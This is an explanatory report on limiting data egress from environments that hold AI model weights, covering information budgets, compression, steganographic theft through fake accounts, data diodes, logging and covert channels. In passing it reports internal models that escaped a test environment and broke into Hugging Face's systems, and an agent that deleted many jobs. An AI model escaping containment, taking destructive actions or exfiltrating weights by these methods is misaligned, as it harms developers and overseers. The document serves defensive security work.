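# Limits on data leaving environments that hold AI model weights

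## Why the size of model weights matters for security

A large language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer. Most of what researchers learn by studying the model fits in a far smaller file, such as a table of scores or a written report. Several groups have therefore proposed limiting *egress*, the data that leaves the computers where an AI company stores and runs its models. If total egress stays well below the size of a usable copy of the model, researchers can still send out their findings, but an attacker who breaks in cannot steal the model.

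### Weights and the consequences of theft

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*, or parameters. The developer sets them through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts text from a huge dataset and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. To answer a question, the computer combines the user's text with the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) puts the average at about four tokens for every three words. For every token, the computer calculates many new intermediate numbers between input and output, called *activations*.

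Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens with weights that are already trained. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Filters on dangerous requests, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't restrict a copy that runs elsewhere.

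A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model weights. It can change a stolen password within minutes, and it can patch or withdraw a model that it serves itself. But stolen weights keep working, and whoever holds them can copy them at will. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

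### From parameters to gigabytes

A *bit* is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can single out one of 1,024 possibilities. Eight bits make a byte. The *precision* of a model is the number of bits that the computer spends on each weight, and 16 is a common choice in training. The size of the file follows:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, with each parameter rounded to one of 16 levels, it takes up 500 gigabytes (GB).

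Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but the trillion-parameter example is realistic. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), which has many co-authors at Google, describes the most capable models as growing beyond trillions of parameters. The weights of such a model come to hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). GLM-5.1, a 2026 model with about 744 billion parameters, would need roughly 1.5 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 372 GB at 4 bits.

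### Why outsiders want more than an API

Most people outside a company reach its models through an API (application programming interface), which sends prompts to the model and returns its answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. They can find many faults this way, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). These tests therefore risk false negatives, where the model can do something harmful but the test misses it.

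Deeper access reduces that danger in several ways. Log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each next token is, let an evaluator estimate performance directly instead of sampling many answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that are ordinarily hidden, and so gives a better upper bound on what the model can do. Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, depends on activations, which let researchers look for internal patterns associated with behaviors such as lying.

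Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public has good reason to doubt companies that check their own work, but that many of the relevant details should stay confidential. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information, under conditions secure enough to reassure the company. RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not prevent safety-critical evaluation.

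Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, and that access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Companies have mostly responded by limiting outsiders' access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations still went through an API as of September 2026.

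The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026 one staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, even on site. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections for such visits, including a limit on what the evaluators may take away.

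### Bringing the research to the weights

A *weight enclave* is an isolated computing environment that contains a model's weights and the machines that use them. Data can leave it only through controlled exits. The term comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that places interpretability work inside such enclaves, along with training and other work that needs direct access to the weights.

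Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model processes false statements differently from true ones. The researcher submits code that runs the model on ten thousand statements inside the enclave, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two kinds of statement apart. The researcher receives an accuracy figure and a chart, and doesn't need a copy of the activations or the weights, which stay in the enclave.

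The nonprofit OpenMined tried a version of this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual trade-off in such evaluations, in which either the evaluators hand over their test questions, which the company might then train on, or the company hands over its weights. The trial treated a model as Anthropic's secret and a set of biology questions as AISI's, but used public stand-ins for both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that these were GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a dataset called CAMEL-bio.

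The two organisations used a rented cloud machine that neither of them owned, with a *secure enclave*. Despite the similar name, a secure enclave is a feature of a processor, not a whole computing environment. The chip encrypts its working memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party can check that fingerprint before sending anything in.

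A researcher wrote the evaluation code in Python against mock versions of the model and the questions, then submitted it with rules for the inputs, outputs and run conditions. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed and approved the code without seeing the other's data. The model and the questions were sent to the secure enclave over encrypted channels only after both approvals. There, the code put the questions to the model. Only the researcher who had started the run received the results, and the enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

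With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and carrying it out took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transfer, execution and delivery of the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Secrecy was also incomplete by design. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code and that the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture.

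The trial tested the procedure but did not show how well the method works at scale. Trask and colleagues do not give a parameter count for their copy of GPT-2. OpenAI published that model in several sizes, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, takes up about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, less than a six-hundredth of the size of the trillion-parameter file. Both sides also used public assets, so there was nothing to steal. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the central milestone, protecting two organisations' actual secrets, had not yet been reached.

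OpenMined and its partners reached it in August 2026. The auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. The prompts were hidden from Google and the weights were hidden from AVERI, whose staff decrypted and judged the answers. The setup still had weak points, because parts of Google's code were closed to inspection and the check on the secure enclave relied on Google's own services. The machine had a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, so the weights were presumably much smaller than those of the largest models.

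The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested a model closer to frontier size, GLM-5.1. It ran the model in a secure enclave across eight processors and captured activations during the run, with controls to restrict and monitor outgoing data. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave's protections slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent. A slowdown of that size would not rule out the method for research, though the paper was written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the platform.

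### Large weights, small findings

The data that left these evaluations was tiny compared with the data that stayed inside. If the 2024 trial returned the full text of five answers of a few hundred words each, its output was about 10 kilobytes (KB). A 5,000-word research report takes up about 30 KB as plain text. A team that exported a thousand such reports every day would need more than 45 years to send out as much data as the trillion-parameter model takes up at 4 bits per weight. Some research produces larger results, especially raw activations, but much of what evaluators want to know fits in a number, a chart or a few pages of prose.

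Limiting the volume of outgoing data protects model weights better than most other secrets because weights take up so much space. A thief who gets 30 KB of a 16-bit weight file has only 15,000 weights out of a trillion. The same limit is nearly useless for smaller secrets, since even a tiny leak may reveal everything that matters. A password is a dozen characters long, one email can expose a source or end a negotiation, and a few lines of source code can contain the trick that a competitor lacks. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) draws the same contrast, using dissidents' emails and source code as its examples. A model's architecture is also a small secret, and RAND points out that an engineer could simply remember it.

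The size of model weights helps protect them only if someone enforces a limit on outgoing data. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, all 2 TB would be gone in 27 minutes. In 2024 RAND listed physical restrictions on bandwidth among the measures that developers should start preparing against the most capable attackers, and Greenblatt argued in detail for upload limits. Anthropic announced such limits on its own systems in 2025, and in March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, included one in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

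## What a limit on outgoing data guarantees

A message of B bits can take at most 2^B forms. A thief must turn the message into a weight file by some procedure that always gives the same file for the same message. The thief can therefore end up with at most 2^B different files, and if none of them is a working copy of the model, the theft fails. Encryption, disguise or a cleverer break-in doesn't raise this limit, because it depends only on how many bits the thief receives. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB of anything.

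Suppose the weights of a tiny model fill 20 bits, so there are 1,048,576 possible files. A 10-bit message can single out only 1,024 of them, so a thief who receives it still has to guess the other 10 bits. If every file was equally likely to begin with, the guess succeeds one time in 1,024. A thief who has received 100 GB of a 500 GB file would have to guess the remaining 400 GB, or 3.2 trillion bits.

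Some weight files are more likely than others, and a close copy would be enough for a thief. A more general version of the argument, which covers both points, is that receiving B bits multiplies the thief's best chance of success by at most 2^B. An outsider who receives nothing could guess the message by tossing a coin B times. The guess would match the real message with probability 1/2^B, so the outsider would succeed at least 1/2^B times as often as the thief. If outsiders have practically no chance of producing a working copy by luck, the thief needs a long message to have a good chance of success.

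### Exits and payloads

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights only on the routes it covers. A full copy could still leave through a backup on an ordinary server, a forgotten maintenance connection or a disk in someone's bag. The weights could also leave in pieces through many routes with separate limits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The developer therefore has to add up the traffic from every site that holds the same weights.

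A message can also carry information outside its contents. If the receiver can tell in which of 1,024 possible milliseconds a packet left, its timing can convey ten bits that are not included in a count of the contents. This is a *covert channel*, a way of sending information through something not designed for communication. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that engineers could keep such channels negligible compared with ordinary traffic. He adds that they might have to keep attackers out of the computers that operate the outgoing cable, which is harder than securing one monitoring device.

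B should be compared with the size of the *payload*, the smallest file from which an attacker could rebuild a useful model. The payload can be much smaller than the file on the developer's disks, because an attacker could round the weights more coarsely, or use the developer's processors to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that instead. Greenblatt thought the training would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for some time.

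A limit on volume also doesn't stop attackers from using the model on the servers that hold it. Someone who controls those servers could have the model write malicious software, and the few kilobytes of code would fit under any practical limit. Greenblatt considers such unmonitored use less bad than the loss of the weights, since it ends when the developer discovers the intrusion.

### What the receiver already has

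The size of the payload also depends on *side information*, whatever the receiver already has that resembles the stolen file. In information theory, a file's *conditional description length* is the length of the shortest message that would let a receiver with given side information rebuild it.

Suppose a file holds 1,000 weights of 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in all, and a thief already has a public model whose weights differ in only ten places. An accomplice inside the enclave needs to send only the ten corrections. Each correction takes 14 bits, ten to identify the position and four to give the new value, for a total of 140 bits. A limit of 1,000 bits would therefore let this thief rebuild the file perfectly, although it would stop a thief who starts from nothing.

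The accomplice also needs the public model to work out the differences. If the limit applies only to outgoing data, the attacker can send that model in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out more generally that two parties who share a model need to send only the difference between what it would produce and what they want to say.

If a developer trains its model from scratch, a public model with nearly identical weights is unlikely to exist. A company that fine-tunes an open model is much more exposed, since anyone can download the starting point. A leaked earlier version of the same model can also serve as side information, as can anything the thief took out last year. A limit that resets each year therefore doesn't protect against a thief who takes data out over several years.

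Nobody can calculate a conditional description length in general. Each successful compression experiment puts an upper limit on the payload's size, but someone may later compress it further. So although the counting argument is a mathematical proof, the claim that the payload exceeds B is an estimate, and a developer needs to leave a wide margin for error.

### Alarms, rate limits and lifetime budgets

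Limits on outgoing data differ in what happens when traffic reaches the limit. An *alarm threshold* alerts staff but lets the data through, so on its own it doesn't cap how much can be stolen. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an alarm set at 1 GB would go off in less than a second, but a 500 GB copy of the weights would take under seven minutes to send. The alarm helps only if a person or an automatic switch cuts the connection before then, and it never goes off if the thief stays below the threshold.

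An *egress cap* blocks or delays outgoing data that exceeds a set limit. A cap on speed, called a rate limit, guarantees a minimum time for a complete theft, equal to the payload size divided by the permitted rate. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, gives the example of 1 GB a day, at which 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. Karvonen notes that compression would shorten this. At the same rate, a 100 GB payload would take only 100 days.

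Legitimate traffic comes in bursts, so a rate limit has to leave some room above the average. In online comments about this work, Rinberg points to existing methods that let through short bursts but enforce a hard total over a longer period, such as a day. The guarantee then depends on that total, not on the speed of any one burst.

Rinberg divides thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can respond, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes so long that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time it finishes. A rate limit can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, and monitoring can then force the thief to slow down further to avoid detection. The delay reduces the commercial value of a stolen model, but it helps less if the model could help someone build a weapon, since the model would still have that ability two years later.

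An *information budget* is the number of bits that users may export over a stated period. A lifetime budget is an information budget whose period lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing. If it is smaller than the payload, even an intruder who is never detected cannot steal the complete weights through the counted exits. The developer has to count exports from closely related versions of the model against the same budget, since one version can serve as side information for another.

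When a lifetime budget is used up, legitimate exports have to stop too. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post about the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, says the main difficulty for a company with customers is that it cannot set the limit below the amount of data it needs to send them. In an example from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a service sends out so much data that a 1 TB model could leave in about a day.

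### Greenblatt's estimate for a public service

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that a company might be able to serve the public under a lifetime budget. If a company spent far more computing power running its best model for customers than it had spent training it, the company would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected a model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training.

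Developers who follow *Chinchilla scaling*, a rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training computation, train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model processes a similar number of tokens in use, it also processes tens of tokens per parameter there.

Most of those tokens do not need to leave the data centre. Models process far more input tokens than they generate, and the user already has the prompt. The model's intermediate reasoning and any draft answers the system rejects can also stay inside. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens sent out might be similar to the number of parameters, or smaller.

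A rough calculation shows how compression could make a model's total output smaller than its weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one later. A developer that trains on 20 tokens per parameter and uses as much computation running the model as training it will therefore process about 60 tokens per parameter in use. If nine in ten of them are prompt tokens, six are output. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so uncompressed output would be around six times the size of 16-bit weights. Compressed to one bit per token, it would be less than half their size. But at the top of Greenblatt's range, a model processes a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. That gives 200 output tokens per parameter, so even at one bit per token the output would be about 12 times the size of the weights.

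Greenblatt then made an estimate for GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. He assumed that the weights of GPT-4 came to 10^12 bytes (1 TB) after compression, and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters. This put GPT-6 at 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB. For the output he imagined that the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth:

10^5 tokens × 8 × 10^9 people = 8 × 10^14 tokens

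8 × 10^14 tokens × 0.1 bits ÷ 8 = 10^13 bytes

All the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. Greenblatt checked the number of tokens against a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of them, it wrote about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If output grows tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would write 2 × 10^14 tokens, reasonably close to the number in the books.

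Greenblatt acknowledged that the figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. It assumes that a weaker model outside the data centre helps to decode the answers, and the experiments in his post achieved a little under 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights, leaving no safety margin.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break through a data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about 60 per cent to a weaker claim, that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and that no experts had reviewed the post.

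### Token volumes since 2024

Total use has since passed the 800 trillion tokens that Greenblatt chose as an obviously massive volume for the whole life of GPT-6. Google's monthly volume rose from about 500 trillion tokens in May 2025 to about 1 quadrillion in July. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, puts use in China at over 140 trillion tokens a day, which adds up to 800 trillion in less than six days. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, Google's APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, a rate that reaches 800 trillion in about 17 days.

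These totals cover many models, so figures for a single model are more useful here. At least the Google totals also include the tokens that the models read. Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion tokens through Google's API within about 16 days of its launch in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). At that rate, it would process about 1,100 trillion tokens in six months. If a tenth of those were output, which is only an assumption, the model would send out about 110 trillion tokens, a little over half of the GPT-6 total that Greenblatt calculated from Altman's figure.

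His forecast of output therefore looks reasonable, but he probably expected much larger weights. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 2 TB, a fiftieth of the 100 TB he allowed. Six months of output on Neon's scale would be about 14 TB at 1 bit per token, or seven copies of such a model. At 0.1 bits per token it would be 1.4 TB, which is less than one copy at 16 bits but nearly three at 4 bits. For a popular model of that size, a lifetime budget large enough to serve the customers would also be large enough for a thief to send out the weights.

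Greenblatt later wrote that he found the strategy somewhat less compelling because companies were moving towards smaller models and spending more computation on each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up about 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter. He did not change his view much, because most of the extra computation goes into reasoning that users don't need to receive.

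The original argument was also about a company's best model. Greenblatt warned in 2024 that it would work less well for weaker models built to be cheap to run. *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) describes Neon as a mid-tier model. A larger model with fewer users, or one kept for the company's own staff, is more likely to stay within a lifetime budget.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

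A public service that sends out more data than the weights contain can still be hard to steal from, because a thief can use only part of the traffic. This *usable fraction* is the share of outgoing bits that could carry stolen data without anyone noticing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of such a theft.

In their scenario the attacker has already taken over the server and can read the weights, but has nobody in the building to carry out a disk. The developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only normal-looking answers. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers, a technique called *steganography*, and collects them through a large number of fake user accounts. The number of days needed is

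T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits that each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts that the attacker controls, and s is the usable fraction. If the developer has the same probability p of discovering the attack on each day, the attacker's chance of finishing first is

(1 − p)^T

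Brown and colleagues chose numbers for an attack on a model like GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 TB. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the bits they receive, so 600 megabytes of stolen data can leave per day. The attacker faces a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery each day.

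Without compression the theft takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and almost always fails. If the attacker can shrink the weights to 1/32 of their size, or half a bit per parameter, it takes about 188 days and usually succeeds. Brown and colleagues also considered users who receive one image a day in addition to the text, at 1.5 megabytes per image. Their inputs give these results:

| What each user receives per day | Size of the stolen copy | Days needed | Chance of success |
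|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ten pages of text | Full | 6,000 | 0.25% |
| Ten pages of text | 1/32 | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | Full | 118 | 89% |
| Text and one image | 1/32 | 3.7 | 99.6% |

The daily image multiplies the traffic by 51, so it helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. As a partial remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that assemble images and sound for users. The connection out of the servers that hold the weights would then need only enough capacity for text.

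Most of the inputs are guesses. The 200,000 accounts are 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, the largest share that Brown and colleagues thought an attacker could control without arousing suspicion. The usable fraction of a tenth is better supported, because earlier work on steganography hid up to 5 bits in an English word, which takes up about 40 bits as plain text. But Brown and colleagues used the same fraction for images, where they acknowledge that an attacker might do better. The 32-fold compression is an extreme setting, and they ran full evaluations of compression only on models far smaller than GPT-4.

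The chance of discovery matters most, and Brown and colleagues call it highly situational. If it were 1 per cent a day instead of 0.1, theft of the compressed weights in the text-only case would succeed about 15 per cent of the time instead of 83. The formula keeps this chance the same even if the attacker sends 51 times as much data per day, which probably makes theft in the image cases look too easy. It also leaves out the risk that the attacker is discovered while compressing the weights on the developer's own machines.

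A research enclave doesn't have many customers whose traffic could hide a theft, but having few users protects the weights only if those users take out little data. If 20 researchers each exported ten pages of text a day, and a thief could somehow use every bit to carry the weights, even the compressed copy would take more than 500 years to leave. If each of them exported 1 GB a day, it could leave in six days.

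## How outgoing data is limited, counted and logged

At one bit per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up 125 GB. A developer might treat that as the payload and aim to keep it inside the enclave for two years, which is about 63 million seconds. The outgoing line then has to be slow:

125 GB = 10^12 bits

10^12 bits ÷ 63,100,000 seconds ≈ 15,800 bits per second

This is about 16 kilobits per second. At that rate, a 30 KB report would take 15 seconds to send, and a 1 GB file almost six days. All the users together could export about 170 MB a day. The payload is only an estimate, so a developer who wanted a tenfold safety margin would limit the line to 1.6 kilobits per second, and the report would take two and a half minutes.

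The calculation holds only if no data leaves by another route and nobody can make the line run faster. Most of the engineering goes into ensuring these two conditions.

### The route of a single file

Suppose the researcher who trained a classifier on a model's activations wants to take a table of accuracy figures out of the environment. Designs for handling such transfers differ, but a simple one works as follows.

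The researcher's session has no connection to the outside and can only copy the table to a *staging area*, a separate machine that holds files awaiting release. That machine freezes the file so that neither the researcher nor malicious software in the session can swap the contents after the checks. It also calculates the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

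A program then checks the format. It might accept plain text and tables of numbers up to a set size, and reject PDFs and office documents, which can contain other files. A stricter version copies the numbers into a new table, without any comments, hidden fields or spare bytes. Someone could still encode stolen data in the numbers themselves, which a format check cannot detect.

The gateway, the machine that controls the exit, next counts the bytes that will cross the line. The count has to include the file name, the packet headers and any repeat transmissions, since a thief could use any of them to carry data out. The gateway subtracts the total from the remaining allowance before it sends anything. If it sent the data first, an attacker could avoid using up any of the allowance by crashing the gateway before it updated the allowance. Finally, the gateway writes a log entry, puts the table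 in a queue and sends it when the line is free.

A developer could easily overlook the researcher's own screen as a way for data to leave. Remote-desktop software sends video of the screen, and at 5 megabits per second that stream could carry 125 GB in 56 hours. Researchers therefore have to use terminals inside the protected area or work in plain text over the slow line, where every character counts towards the total.

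### Limits that hold after a break-in

An attacker with administrator rights can change a speed limit set in a firewall. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, but a developer should still plan for an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave.

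A hardware limit can hold against such an intruder because the speed depends on a part that no command can change. An old example is a serial line, which sends one bit at a time at a pace set by a clock. At 19,200 bits per second, a common speed, two of every ten bits usually mark the start and end of a character. The other eight carry 15,360 bits of data per second, just under the rate in the example above. A cautious developer would still calculate the leak time from the full 19,200, because an attacker who controls the transmitter might put stolen data in the marker bits too. At that rate, the payload would take 603 days to leave instead of 753.

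On an ordinary computer, software sets the speed of the serial port. The fixed clock therefore has to sit in a separate box between the gateway and the outside, and nobody should be able to reconfigure that box over a network. Many devices sold as hardware are small computers that run their own updatable software. If an intruder can update that software remotely, the box offers little more protection than the firewall. Someone could also replace the box by hand, so it has to be kept in a locked room.

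Another advantage of a fixed-speed line over most security measures is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it slows an intruder's traffic as much as a researcher's.

### One-way links and independent counters

Most network connections carry traffic in both directions, even when the user only wants to receive something. If the enclave downloads a dataset, its computers send back short acknowledgements that the packets have arrived. With packets of 1,500 bytes and a 40-byte acknowledgement for every second packet, downloading 1 TB sends out about 13 GB. Only part of each acknowledgement could carry stolen data, but that data would bypass the limited line.

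A *one-way link*, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. Software cannot make the sensor emit light, so nothing can travel back. If the enclave receives all its code and data through such a link, with the sensor on the inside, that route cannot carry data out.

A developer can put another one-way link on the slow outgoing line, with the sensor on the outside. Outsiders then cannot use that line to send commands to malicious software in the enclave, though they might still hide commands in the incoming data. With a one-way link, the sender never learns whether a file arrived intact, so it has to add error-correcting data or send the file twice, and both use up part of the allowance.

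An independent counter shows whether the gateway logs everything it sends. A splitter on the outgoing fibre diverts a little of the light to a separate device, which counts the bits and cannot transmit on the line. At the end of each day, staff compare its total with the gateway's log. If the log shows exports of 150 MB, including headers and retransmitted data, and the counter shows 170 MB, 20 MB left without being logged.

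A single counter could be faulty, or its manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. A developer can guard against this by adding a second counter from a different supplier, run by a different team. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to encryption between sites, requiring two devices from different suppliers, one after the other. Besides raising an alarm, a counter can enforce a cap on volume if it controls a switch that cuts the line at a set total and only a person with a physical key can reconnect it.

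### What the log should record

Investigators often need a log months after the event. If they discover in June that an intruder entered in March, they will want to know everything that left in between. A useful entry therefore records

- who asked for the export, for which project, and when
- the destination
- the file's hash, format and size, before and after compression
- the version of the model, and the code and inputs that produced the file
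- the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the release
- the allowance that remained afterwards.

The log should also include refused requests, since a series of them may come from someone testing the checks. The developer should keep a copy of each outgoing file as well as its hash, because a hash can confirm which file left but cannot show what was in it. These copies need little storage, since the slow line can send at most 125 GB in two years. But the archive needs the same protection as the weights, because if someone smuggled the weights out in pieces, it would contain all the pieces.

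An intruder who can edit the log can erase the evidence, so the gateway should immediately send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes, ideally over a dedicated one-way link. Neither the researchers nor the enclave's administrators should have an account on that machine. Each entry can also include the hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who took over the logging machine could recalculate the whole chain, so someone has to regularly store the latest hash elsewhere.

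Two incidents at Anthropic, neither involving the loss of weights, show how a log can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts that in one of them, traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors ran for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. In that time, about 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

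In the other incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it. An export system can avoid such gaps if the gateway sends nothing until the logging machine has stored the entry for it.

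Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic says one purpose is to prevent the theft of models.

### Covert channels

A counter on the cable misses data that leaves by a covert channel, such as the timing of packets. As a rough guide, the US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, rated covert channels of less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The department classed rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Where possible, it wanted systems to be able to audit the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

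| Rate of the covert channel | Data leaked per year | Time to leak 125 GB |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 bit every 10 seconds | 0.4 MB | 317,000 years |
| 1 bit per second | 3.9 MB | 31,700 years |
| 100 bits per second | 394 MB | 317 years |

The Orange Book dealt with computers that held classified documents, and a leak of 3.9 MB a year is enough for well over a hundred 30 KB reports. The same leak is negligible for model weights. Even at 100 bits per second, which the Defense Department considered high, copying the weights out would take centuries.

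However, 160 machines that each leaked 100 bits per second would together match the 16-kilobit line, and a large enclave may contain thousands of machines. The thief would need to observe the machines separately, for instance through their radio emissions, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for the machines that process protected models.

The gateway can close the timing channel on the outgoing line by sending blocks of equal size at equal intervals and filling the empty ones with random data. Otherwise, sending one packet per second with ten bits hidden in the timing of each would leak 39 MB a year. That is only about 0.01% of a 500 GB weight file, but it is more than enough to hold passwords or source code.

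### From RAND's advice to a draft standard

RAND's 2024 report called for physical limits on bandwidth between the devices or networks that contain weights and the outside world. It listed these limits with two other long-term projects: completely isolated networks for research and training, and special hardware that would let users query a model without being able to read its weights. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the report mapped 38 routes of attack and defined five security levels. The top level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states.

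Version 0.1 of the task force's draft standard, from March 2026, makes the advice a requirement. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They place the weight enclaves inside a larger company network that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers work and less capable models run in the larger network, and the bandwidth limit applies to data passing into it from an enclave.

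The limit appears under a control called SC-7(10). In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue of security controls, SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent the unauthorised removal of data and to test their defences. Thiergart and colleagues add that hardware must cap the outgoing flow from each weight enclave at a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They also require organisations to account for the bandwidth used and to monitor traffic for hidden data. The hardware cap is a fallback in case all these measures fail. The draft does not set the rate, since it depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

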